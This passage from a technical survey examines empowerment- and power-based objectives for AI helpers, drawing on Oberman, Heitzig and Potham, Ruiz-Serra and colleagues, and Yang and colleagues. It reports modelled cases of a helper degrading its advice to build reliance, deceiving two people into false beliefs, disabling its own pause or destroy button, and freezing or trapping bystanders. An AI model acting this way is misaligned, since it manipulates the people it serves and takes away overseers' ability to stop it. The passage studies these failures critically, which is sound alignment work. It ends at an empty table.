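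The adviser in this model earns the person's approval, and people who rely on it more approve of it more. In each round, it can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, building reliance lowers approval by 0.1 immediately. If the person doesn't yet rely on the adviser, it then raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, these later gains add up to 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, so the best policy is to always give the most helpful answer. In a session of 16 rounds, they add up to 0.102, so the best policy includes building reliance. If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser keeps building it until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, this rises to about 90%.

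Checking before deployment that people seldom follow the advice does not limit the later loss, because the conversations themselves change how often people follow it (ε). Oberman finds two safeguards that work better. Capping ε limits how much of their guarantee the person can lose, and resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither reverses harm already done, such as the sale of a house on bad advice, and both limit useful help.

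The model greatly simplifies reliance. It uses a single number for all kinds of advice and assumes that the person's goals never change. The person cannot use the advice to make a better plan of their own, for example by inferring from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. The model also leaves out the decline of unaided skills, which is a large part of the driver's problem. The results are mathematical and do not come from observing people.

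Oberman's adviser is rewarded for approval rather than for the person's options, so the model does not show that an option-rewarded helper would also build reliance. Such a helper has a related problem, because its reward usually counts options that the person has only while the helper is there. Suppose a person can reach 8 places alone and 32 with a helper that takes them wherever they ask. Their empowerment is 3 bits alone and 5 bits with the helper. If they become less able to get around and can reach only 2 places alone, their empowerment without the helper falls to 1 bit, but the helper's reward is still 5 bits.

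As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the helper assume it has a small chance of becoming an agent that acts at random or works against people's power. Suppose that chance is 1% per step and the change is permanent. With a discount factor of 0.99, about half of the total discount weight falls on steps after the change, so the helper has a strong reason to preserve the person's own abilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, the share is only 8%. The remedy also requires a model of how quickly people lose skills they don't use.

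### Changing the objective

Franzmeyer and colleagues stopped their helper from blocking the corridor by using a long horizon and a high discount factor. These settings don't help when the recipient cannot leave its goal room. With a discount factor of 0.99, the recipient staying in the hall is worth 200 bits, while its leaving the hall is still worth 2. A designer also can't lengthen the horizon of policy entropy.

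If the designer knows the task, adding a reward for it can solve the hall problem, but the weight on options must be low enough, as with the hovering copilot. Suppose the helper earns c points per bit of options, plus 1 point when the recipient enters its goal room on the next step. Letting the recipient go is then better only if c is below (1 − γ)/2. That limit is 0.05 with γ at 0.9 and 0.005 with γ at 0.99, so a more far-sighted helper needs a much smaller weight. In a new environment, the designer may find it hard to choose the right weight without first watching the helper fail.

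When the designer doesn't know the task, the helper could learn about the recipient's goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest starting with equal weight on every possible goal and then giving more weight to likely ones. Suppose the recipient wants to be in one of four rooms. The helper can let it into the first room, which it can never leave, or keep it where it can enter any of the other three. With equal weights, the helper keeps the three goals open. It lets the recipient into the first room once it is more than 50% sure that the recipient wants to be there. This seems to me the most natural remedy for the hall problem, but the helper can again make the mistakes of goal inference.

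The option measure could serve as a constraint on the helper rather than as its objective. The helper could then do some other task as long as people's power never falls, or never falls below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy. When the recipient enters its goal room, its options fall from 2 bits to zero, so a helper that strictly obeyed the constraint would have to keep the recipient out. A better constraint might compare the recipient's options with what they would be if the helper did nothing. The helper then couldn't lock the recipient in a room, but could let it walk into one. However, the helper would need to predict what would happen if it did nothing, and the constraint would still let it unsettle the recipient's habits, since doing so raises effective empowerment.

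The helper can also stop short of full maximisation. Heitzig and Potham have it follow a Boltzmann policy, with base 2 because the values are in bits, to limit the damage when the measure leaves out something important or the helper's model is wrong. This helps little when the error is large. In the hall, keeping the recipient inside scores 18 bits higher than letting it leave, so with β at 1 the odds of keeping it there are about 262,000 to 1. Lowering β to 0.1 cuts those odds to 3.5 to 1. But opening the useful door adds only 1.32 bits per step, or 13.2 in total, so at this β the odds of opening it are 2.5 to 1, and the helper leaves it shut almost 30% of the time. Softer maximisation weakens good help along with bad because the helper cannot tell a mistaken gain from a real one.

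Softness can also add risks. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that gives people more power by opening boxes of switches, but a growing share of the switches would destroy the world. Because the robot sometimes acts at random, it might press one of these. A robot that accounts for this stops opening boxes at some point, and a softer one stops sooner. But the softer robot is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but act less randomly so that it makes fewer.

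## Would counting achievable goals be a better measure?

Counting the goals a person could achieve fixes a flaw in the information measures, which can give high scores to controls that are useless to the person. But the helper then needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. The only experiment so far used a small grid and a simulated person.

### Buttons that do the wrong thing

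Suppose a person has four buttons that lead to four rooms, and someone swaps the wiring overnight. Each button still leads to exactly one room, so empowerment stays at 2 bits. Effective empowerment doesn't fall either, if the person keeps pressing each button as often as before. But if the person doesn't know about the swap, they press the kitchen button and end up in the garage.

*First Contact* makes the same point about a keyboard. Shuffling the keys leaves the mutual information between keypresses and characters unchanged, although typing becomes much harder. The paper therefore adds the mutual information between the situation and the person's command, which falls when a confusing interface makes the person try commands at random. In a study with 12 people using a mouse with altered controls, less than 30 minutes of training produced an interface that got them to their targets faster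 than a random one.

The remedy works only if people act less consistently when the controls confuse them. If someone confidently keeps pressing the old kitchen button after the swap, the interface's score stays the same.

### Influence, revelation and success

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Empowerment measures how much the person could influence the path of future states.
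- Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and that path, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching.
- Individual power, which comes from Heitzig and Potham, measures how reliably the person would reach each possible goal if they pursued it.

Their main theorem puts these in order:

B ≤ I(G; path) ≤ I(actions → path) ≤ E

G is the person's goal, E is empowerment, and the third quantity is the information that the person's actual actions carry into the path. B is a minimum calculated from individual power W. With N equally likely goals and W at zero or above,

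B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2ᵂ/N

and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The theorem assumes that no path satisfies two goals and that no goal is already satisfied at the start.

The argument for B uses a hypothetical observer who guesses the person's goal by checking which goal the path satisfied. If the person usually reaches their goal, the guess is usually right, so the path must contain a lot of information about the goal. The other two inequalities hold because the goal affects the path only through the person's actions, and because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the actual one.

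None of this works in reverse. In one example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps, and the helper can activate either the doors or a board of seven light switches. With the board, the person can flip one switch or wait at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never, which makes 13 paths, or 3.7 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment activates the board, and the person cannot reach any of their goals. (Theorem 3.1, on effective empowerment and reward, assumes goals spread over every state, which would include the light patterns.)

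Goal revelation would favour the doors, but it has the same relabelling problem. If the person reaches whichever of two goals they want 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in a failure state, swapping the two outcomes leaves revelation at 0.9 bits, and only individual power changes.

The measures agree better in ordinary situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 57.8% of environments, and revelation agreed with B on the best state in 41.8%. Random picks among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so their comparison to a coin flip understates this agreement. The simulation favoured agreement, though, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any labels.

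They also derive a minimum for revelation that can be calculated using only records of how often people reach their goals and how many goals each path satisfies. With four goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one goal satisfied per path, people reveal at least 1.37 bits. They propose using this minimum to monitor deployed systems, not as a reward. A monitor would also have to check the success rate, since the minimum is still 0.42 bits if people never reach the goal they want but always satisfy another.

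### A formula for power

In August 2025, Heitzig and Potham defined a person's power in a state as

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals g the person might have. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen, and V is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. If the person can reach any of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k. The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1, which makes unreliable goals count for less. With ζ = 2, a goal the person reaches half the time counts a quarter as much as one they always reach.

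The table applies this measure to the four buttons. Each room is a possible goal, ζ = 2, and the person makes no mistakes with controls they understand.

| Case | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Each button leads to its own room, and the person knows which | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each button leads to its own room, but the person has to guess which | 2 bits | −2 bits |
| Every button leads to a random room | 0 | −2 bits |
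| Every button leads to room 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike empowerment, power can distinguish the first two cases. If the person wrongly trusts the old labels, their chance of achieving each goal is zero, and power falls to minus infinity.

In the last two rows, a helper that cannot repair random controls gains 2 bits by making every button lead to the same room. This less desirable effect follows from Heitzig and Potham's decision to reward certainty. At ζ = 1, both cases score zero.

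Power is never below empowerment when the person is fully rational and makes a single choice, the goals are the possible outcomes, and ζ is 1. For the recipient at the fork whose choice prevails nine times in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits and power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits. With ζ above 1, power is an upper limit on empowerment minus a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. Neither relation holds for people who make mistakes. If a person with four working buttons presses the right one 71% of the time, their power at ζ = 1 is 1.51 bits, while their empowerment is still 2 bits.

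### What the person knows and expects

The helper estimates V using the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice described earlier. The model also gives the person fixed expectations about what other people will do, which represent social norms. If drivers expect each other to keep right, they keep right themselves, so a helper that drove on the left would cause collisions and reduce the other drivers' power.

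The model treats the helper's own behaviour differently. The person plans as if the helper will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham use this assumption so that the helper gains from making commitments, such as labelling its buttons truthfully. They don't claim that the assumption is realistic.

For example, suppose a helper can do task A or task B, the person wants one of them, and ζ is 2. If the helper does A without asking, the person's power is zero bits. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess, and power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a person with β = 2 presses the right one 88% of the time. Power is then 0.63 bits, the highest of the three, so the helper labels the buttons.

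However, the labels are worth offering only if the person presses the right button at least 71% of the time. If the person is less reliable, the helper scores higher by doing one of the tasks unasked. A person who makes many mistakes may need clear labels most, but here they get no say in which task the helper does.

### How many options to offer

A helper that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's helper stops at some point because a person makes more mistakes with a longer menu. Suppose each of k options achieves a different goal, and the person values the right option at 1 and the others at 0. The probability of picking the right one is

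p = exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1)

so power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ p. Adding an option raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when

1/k = ζ / (exp(β) + k − 1)

which gives k = (exp(β) − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
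| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits |

So with the best menu in this case, the person chooses wrongly 40% of the time. If the person is more rational and ζ stays the same, the helper keeps adding options until the person chooses wrongly almost half the time. A designer would need a ζ of about 10 for a fairly rational person to choose correctly 90% of the time.

The best menu size also depends heavily on β, rising from 2 options at β = 1 to 19 at β = 3 and about 22,000 at β = 10. A menu with 22,000 items would be impractical, but the model leaves out the effort of reading it. The idea that menus can be too long is sensible, but these numbers are not a guide to how long a menu should be.

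The Boltzmann model also handles similar options badly. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of someone choosing between two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right. The model predicts that they go left half the time. Adding two more routes that closely resemble the one on the right lowers that prediction to a quarter. The model would therefore count near-copies of a wrong option in a menu as separate distractions, although most people would see them as one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that random error cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

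*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the Boltzmann policy from axioms as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of people. One axiom requires that the relative preference between two options not depend on what else is available, and Pitis accepts that this fails for similar options. In that theory, being able to choose has value in itself, and adding an option never makes a menu worse. The limit on menu size therefore requires not only Boltzmann choice but also treating each wrong pick as a failure and setting ζ above 1.

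### Adding up several people

When several people are present, Heitzig and Potham give the helper the reward

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η

where the sum runs over the people. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much the helper favours those with little power, and η (eta) discourages uneven power over time. This gives the helper a reason to avoid harming bystanders, as long as the designer includes them in the sum.

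With ξ at 1, a person with no bits of power adds 1 to the sum, a person with one bit adds 0.5, and a person with two bits adds 0.25. The helper tries to minimize the sum, so each further bit for the same person is worth half as much as the one before. If it can distribute four bits between two people who have none, an equal split gives a sum of 0.5, while assigning all four to one person gives 1.06.

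The formula also protects a person's last choice between two options. Taking that choice away reduces their power from one bit to zero and raises the sum by 0.5. Someone else who already has one bit contributes only 0.5 to the sum, and no amount of extra power can bring that contribution below zero. So the second person's gain is always smaller than the first person's loss, and smaller still if the second person started with more than one bit.

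This protection covers a trade with only one other person. Raising two others from one bit to three reduces the sum by 0.75, which more than makes up for the 0.5. In general, gains to k other people who each have one bit cannot make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is one person when ξ is 1 (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). Protecting someone's last choice against gains to eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33, and the helper would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

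The protection also applies to each step separately, so later gains can outweigh a loss. Suppose two people have one bit each, and the helper can take away one person's choice for one step to give the other person two bits for the next three steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and η = 1.1, this trade scores better than leaving both alone.

### What such a helper would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the helper's behaviour in several small examples, including one about asking for confirmation. A person orders A or B but says the wrong thing 10% of the time. The helper can ask them to confirm, and starts again if the answers don't match. Asking once reduces the rate of wrong results from 10% to 1.2%, and asking twice reduces it to 0.14%. If the person is fairly patient (a discount factor of 0.99), the helper asks twice and then obeys. If the person is impatient, the helper doesn't ask.

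The helper usually divides resources equally. But if each extra unit adds more power than the last, the helper may give most or all of the resources to one person.

The helper is very reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves. In the example, the helper can give a person with about 100 achievable goals a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. With a discount factor of 0.99, the helper provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step. This seems right for the pill, but the formula treats any choice that permanently removes options the same way, including a good one such as entering the goal room with no exit.

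The helper may also deceive people. Suppose two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 probability of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person has a probability of 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a probability of 1/6. Each person does better by doing the opposite of what the other does, so the helper gains by convincing each that the other won't cooperate. Both then cooperate because of a false belief. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum is 3.6, compared with 10 when their beliefs are correct and only one cooperates. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the helper for gaps between what people expect of each other and what they do. The penalty would have to be weighed against the gain in power, so it might reduce deception without ending it.

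In the last example, the helper has a pause button and a destroy button. Both add to the person's options, but a destroyed helper can never assist them again, so the helper usually disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button on. Suppose the person can achieve 100 goals with the helper, and each button has a 0.1% to 1% chance of being used at each step. If the destroy button's chance is 1%, the helper always disables it. If it is 0.1%, the helper leaves the button on only if the person could achieve at least about 92 goals without help.

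The helper may also disable its own pause button. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham consider a person who can achieve 100 goals with the helper and 90 while it is paused. The helper leaves the button enabled only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. Someone who often wants to stop the helper would therefore lose the ability to do so. Designers who want a reliable off switch would have to build it separately, so that the helper cannot disable it.

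### A key and a door

The only experiment used a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. Every open cell was a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham first trained a model of how the person would move toward each cell and then trained the helper with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. In all five runs, the helper fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped out of the way.

This result is better than the anonymous 2023 project's, where a helper rewarded for options learned almost nothing in a grid with a key. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that goal counting was the reason. Opening the door also increases the number of reachable states, so rewarding that simpler measure might have led to the same behaviour. This experiment also had only one person and no confusing controls, so it did not test the formula's main advantages, which are that it can handle relabelled buttons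 and several people.

### What the revised theory changes

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham rebuilt the theory from axioms, without new experiments. The axioms include that adding an unreachable goal should not change a person's power, and that the power from two unrelated situations should add up. Together, the axioms imply that the formula must be the logarithm of a sum of terms, each raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1.

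The axiom behind ζ is the most debatable. It requires a person's power to rise when a goal that is already easier to reach becomes easier still and a harder one becomes harder in exchange. Someone who can reach one goal 80% of the time and another 20% of the time must have more power than someone who can reach each goal half the time. The 80/20 split is better for a person who wants the first goal and worse for one who wants the second, so a helper that isn't assumed to know people's goals has little reason to prefer it.

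Delay now counts against a goal, so V becomes a discounted probability. In the confirmation example, the helper now asks only once, because a second question would delay even a correct order. The theory also no longer requires a particular model of the person. The mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice is now an example in an appendix, and designers can use any model that predicts how people would act given each goal.

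Counting achievable goals also means that power can never fall below zero, because the current state always satisfies at least one possible goal. This weakens the main argument for setting ζ to 2, which was that a person facing four random rooms should score −2 bits, to mirror the 2 bits for full control. Heitzig and Potham's other reasons for choosing 2 are mainly about mathematical simplicity.

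### Who writes the list of goals?

The formula gives every goal on the list the same importance, so a goal counts for more if the designer splits it into several, such as one for each shelf in a library. Counting states has the same weakness. This kind of counting is hard to avoid, because Pattanaik and Xu (1990) prove in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that three plausible axioms about freedom of choice leave counting as the only way to rank sets of options. For goals that a person can reach with certainty, Heitzig and Potham's formula is also a count.

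Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a possible goal as one way to avoid choosing a list. But then every pattern of the seven light switches is also a goal, and the board can again score higher than the doors. For a fully rational person in a deterministic world, ignoring delay, power becomes the logarithm of the number of reachable states, which is empowerment. The advantage over empowerment therefore depends on someone choosing which goals to leave off the list.

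Weighting goals by how plausible they are would help. This requires some knowledge of what people want, but knowing that people generally care more about food than about light patterns is much easier than knowing what one person wants now.

The helper might also influence the list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a helper rewarded for power can exploit the choice of goals, which they study in a companion manuscript. If the list comes from a world model that the helper keeps learning, the helper could earn more reward by drawing finer distinctions among things the person can already do.

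### When the model of the person is wrong

The other weak point is the model of the person. If the helper estimates β as 3 when it is really 2, it offers 19 options instead of 6, and the person picks the right one 29% of the time instead of 60%. The helper can correct this kind of error by watching the person. But the formula also depends on how the person would pursue goals they have never had, which is harder to check.

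A wrong model can also bring back the relabelling problem. Suppose someone other than the helper swaps the wiring, and the helper wrongly assumes that the person knows about the swap. The calculated power is still 2 bits, although the person keeps ending up in the wrong room. The cautious assumption about the helper's own actions doesn't cover this case, because the helper didn't make the change. Counting achievable goals therefore solves the problem only if the helper tracks what the person knows about the controls.

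## What happens to people the helper is not assisting?

A helper rewarded for one person's options can reduce other people's. For example, rewarding a hospital robot for a nurse's options gives it no reason to stay out of the way of patients and other staff. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (November 2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found this kind of harm in small simulated grids. They later revised the paper as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, with hundreds of computer-generated grids and a comparison with helpers that work toward the recipient's goal.

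### Measuring the bystander's loss

A bystander can have few options for reasons unrelated to the helper, such as a wall. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the trained helper with a reference helper in the same grid:

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

J is the bystander's empowerment added up over time, with later steps discounted. If J is 12 bits with a reference helper that acts at random and 9 bits with the trained helper, the trained helper has disempowered the bystander by 3 bits.

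To estimate empowerment, they simulate each possible next move many times and let everyone act at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. The score is the mutual information between the first move and the person's final position. These scores are much lower than those from classical empowerment. On a large open floor, someone who can wait or move in four directions scores 0.71 bits, compared with 4.64 bits if they could choose all three moves.

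The estimate also counts options that the bystander never uses, so disempowerment doesn't always mean that the bystander gets less of what they want.

### Trade-off actions

Yang and colleagues call an action a local trade-off if it helps the recipient by at least a set amount and harms the bystander by at least a second set amount. Their theorem links disempowerment to how much more often the trained helper takes such actions than the reference helper does.

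For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so all the steps together have a weight of 10. The trained helper takes a trade-off action 30% of the time and the random helper 10%, so the trained helper's extra trade-off actions have a total weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If each trade-off action reduces the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits, the extra ones reduce it by 1 bit in total. The bystander ends up disempowered unless the helper's other actions restore at least that much.

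This sum is correct if each loss covers a single action, with the reference helper taking over afterwards. But under the paper's definition, the trained helper continues, so the losses from successive actions overlap and can't simply be added. Suppose the helper blocks the bystander at every step, and the bystander loses 1 bit each time and 10 bits in total. Under the paper's definition, the loss for each blocking action also includes the losses from all the later ones, so each loss is 10 bits and the sum is 100. The theorem's qualitative point still holds. A helper can disempower a bystander without any reward for doing so if the actions that help the recipient also happen to reduce the bystander's options.

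### How often it happened

The test suite, Disempower-Grid, uses five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The program that generates them starts the recipient where few neighbouring cells are open and puts boxes next to it. It keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander starts with a clear route to its goal. The recipient and bystander both follow route-planning policies, and neither one's reward depends on the other's.

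Yang and colleagues tested four levels of helper ability, with 100 layouts for each. The weakest helpers can walk around the grid and move adjacent boxes. The most capable can also freeze the bystander for three steps. The table shows the share of layouts in which the helper disempowered the bystander.

| Helper's aim | First level | Second level | Third level | Fourth level, with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
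| Recipient's empowerment | 43% | 56% | 31% | 27% |
| Recipient's inferred goal | 49% | 61% | 58% | 96% |

Helpers that worked toward the recipient's goal were no safer for the bystander. The gaps at the first two levels are small enough to be due to chance, but those at the third and fourth are not. Harm to bystanders is therefore a general problem for helpers that serve one person, not just for those rewarded for the recipient's options.

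The percentages are hard to interpret because the paper gives no minimum loss for a layout to count. If any loss counts, random variation alone could put about half the layouts in the table even if the helper made no difference on average. The 96% is clearly more than noise, but the 27% and 31% could represent a few serious cases or many trivial ones.

The layouts also make harm more likely, since the recipient starts boxed in and the bystander starts free. The first version of the paper used a hand-built grid with a narrow hallway, which made harm even more likely. The empowerment helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations of the key and goal positions on that grid. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, which kept the helper from blocking it with a box. The lower figures for generated grids suggest that the harm is common but depends heavily on the layout.

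### Four kinds of harm

The helpers harmed bystanders in four ways:

- **Standing on the bystander's goal.** People cannot walk through a helper that occupies a cell. Once the recipient is free, the helper may have no reason to move, so it can stay on the one cell the bystander needs.
- **Building a bottleneck.** In the hand-built grid, the helper pushed a box into the hallway to free the recipient and left it there, although it could have pulled it back. It could have helped the recipient just as much by stepping aside.
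- **Leaving the bystander trapped.** Boxes that the helper moves away from the recipient can shut the bystander in, and the helper earns nothing for going back to clear them.
- **Freezing the bystander.** In the first version's example, the helper froze the bystander more often as training went on, although its only reward was the recipient's empowerment.

These harms affect measured empowerment very unevenly. If a bystander could otherwise choose any of 25 cells, a helper standing on one of them reduces the bystander's classical empowerment by only 0.06 bits, even if that cell is the bystander's goal. A frozen bystander scores zero, even if the freeze is about to end, because the estimate counts only the first move, which has no effect.

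### Why goal-directed helpers froze the bystander

The largest gap in the table, 27% against 96%, appears when helpers can freeze the bystander. This is probably because a moving bystander can get in the recipient's way at any point on its route. Freezing the bystander somewhere harmless removes this risk, and a goal-directed helper loses nothing by doing this once it has moved the boxes. Wrong guesses about the goal probably don't explain the harm, since according to the paper's appendix, a helper rewarded for the recipient reaching its goal is also told what that goal is.

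A helper rewarded for empowerment has less reason to freeze anyone. Its score covers only the next three steps, so a distant bystander doesn't affect it. Freezing a bystander in a doorway that the recipient could use lowers the recipient's score.

Part of this restraint comes from modelling the bystander as random. Suppose the bystander is next to a doorway that the recipient is about to use. A bystander that picks at random among waiting and four moves steps into the doorway one time in five, but one whose goal is on the other side steps in every time. The score therefore underestimates the conflict and the benefit of freezing the bystander. A better model of the bystander could make an empowerment helper freeze people more often. The random model doesn't explain all of the restraint, because the helper can also learn from conflicts during training, when the bystander does head for its goal.

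The random reference helper may also lower the 27% figure, because it sometimes freezes the bystander too. If it froze the bystander on one step in ten, the bystander would be frozen about 27% of the time. A trained helper that froze the bystander less often than the random helper did could count as empowering the bystander. A reference helper that did nothing would avoid this problem.

### Rewarding both people's options

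The simplest remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of both people's empowerment, an idea that Yang and colleagues take from van der Heiden and colleagues' work on social empowerment. They tested it in the 106 hallway layouts where the original helper had disempowered the bystander, and it raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of them. They report a rise in 52% of the layouts and no significant change in the other 48%, but the appendix to the paper's first version seems to reverse these shares, with a rise in 51 layouts and the bystander still disempowered in 55.

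Compared with a random helper, the new helper changed the bystander's empowerment only slightly. Empowerment was 2.08% higher in the layouts where it rose and 0.59% lower in the others, and the decrease was not significant. Compared with the helper that served only the recipient, the new helper significantly increased the bystander's reward and significantly reduced the recipient's. In the original hallway grid, both people still did better with the new helper than with a random one.

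*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a conference abstract, described extensions of empowerment that help the recipient without harming a bystander. In the full results, however, protecting the bystander made the helper less useful to the recipient.

A helper that maximises the equally weighted sum of the recipient's and bystander's empowerment can leave the recipient trapped. Suppose moving a box would raise a trapped recipient's empowerment from 1 bit to 3 but lower the bystander's from 4 bits to 1.5. The total would fall from 5 bits to 4.5, so the helper would not move the box. It would move the box if each of the bystander's bits counted for less than 0.8 of one of the recipient's. A helper using Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse sum would also move it, because the recipient starts with so little empowerment.

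### Who should count, and how much?

Yang and colleagues tried only equal weights, but a much smaller weight on the bystander may be enough when the helper has a harmless alternative. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Be Considerate*, using a grid where two agents needed the same key to make a box. The first agent earned its own reward plus α times the second agent's reward. The table shows how the first agent's behaviour depended on α.

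| Weight α | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points to save the other 8, which leaves the total unchanged. If disempowerment in homes and hospitals is mostly like the forgotten key, a small weight would prevent much of it with little loss to the recipient. Yang and colleagues' hallway, where the helper could have stepped aside, looks like such a case. But the recipient got less reward under the equal sum, which suggests the two people's interests sometimes conflict.

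Placing a large weight on one bystander can also harm another. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, the shortest path to an exit crosses someone's garden. The agent walks around the garden when its weight on the owner is 1, but when the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest that instead of using a fixed weight for each person, the helper could count only the person who would be worst off, or give more weight to people with lower expected returns. Heitzig and Potham go further and adopt an axiom of anonymity, under which only the distribution of power matters and not who holds it, so their helper has no primary user. This seems reasonable for a robot in a public square, but less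 so for one that a disabled person relies on to get out of bed.

Even a helper with a primary user may have to serve others. Yang and colleagues cite Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who researches assistive robots and argues that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier. A robot that blocks the caregiver may therefore go unused and fail to help the patient.

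The designer also has to know who the bystanders are. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants built around one user. It finds that these assistants affect people who never use them, for example by drawing sensitive inferences about them or treating their speech as the user's input. A bystander term based on where people can walk would miss these harms. The term also requires a model of each bystander's possible actions, which Yang and colleagues expect to be a problem when there are many bystanders.

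### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to penalise the helper for changing the world more than its task requires. This is attractive because it doesn't need a list of bystanders. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed the penalty

d = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′. It is the average loss of reachability over all states x, ignoring any gains.

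The choice of baseline matters as much as Yang and colleagues' choice of reference helper. Krakovna and colleagues tested three:

- **The starting state.** An agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is an irreversible change.
- **The state if the agent had never acted.** An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be broken.
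- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This avoided both problems.

However, the penalty measures what the helper can reach, not what a bystander can reach. Suppose the helper leaves a box in the hallway and could pull it back. If delays don't count, the helper can still reach every state, so the penalty is zero even though the bystander cannot move the box. If each extra step reduces reachability by 1% and pulling the box back takes two steps, reachability falls by only about 2%. The penalty is larger if the helper can only push the box and cannot undo the change.

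Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a set of extra reward functions, in a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is how much of extra reward i the agent could collect. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra rewards can be random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects in a test grid. In some tests, the agent could bump into a person or stop a pallet from reaching someone.

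This penalty also measures the agent's own abilities. If freezing a bystander for three steps delayed all the extra rewards by three steps, their values would fall by 1.2% at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. With λ at 0.67, the penalty would be 0.008, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task. A helper parked on the bystander's goal would receive no penalty for staying there, because it would be doing nothing. The formula also penalises gains in the agent's abilities, which discourages it from disabling its off switch but could penalise a helper for opening a door that it can use too.

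The right λ is hard to know in advance. In these tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during use, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows other scores in place of the Q-values, and a bystander's empowerment could be one of them, but the system would still need feedback on when it had harmed someone.

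Alamdari and colleagues measure the effect on other people by adding their expected future reward when the agent finishes its task. This should detect the harm from the box in the hallway and the helper on the goal. But the helper needs to know what the bystanders might want, a requirement that option measures were meant to avoid, and different people's rewards may be on different scales. Counting only at the end also misses a freeze that has worn off by then. A second version counts other agents' rewards throughout the task, and a third counts the skills they could still start using at the end, which is closer to an option measure.

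The table shows how strongly each approach should register the harms in Yang and colleagues' grids, judging from the formulas.

| Harm | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Bystander's future reward | Bystander's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
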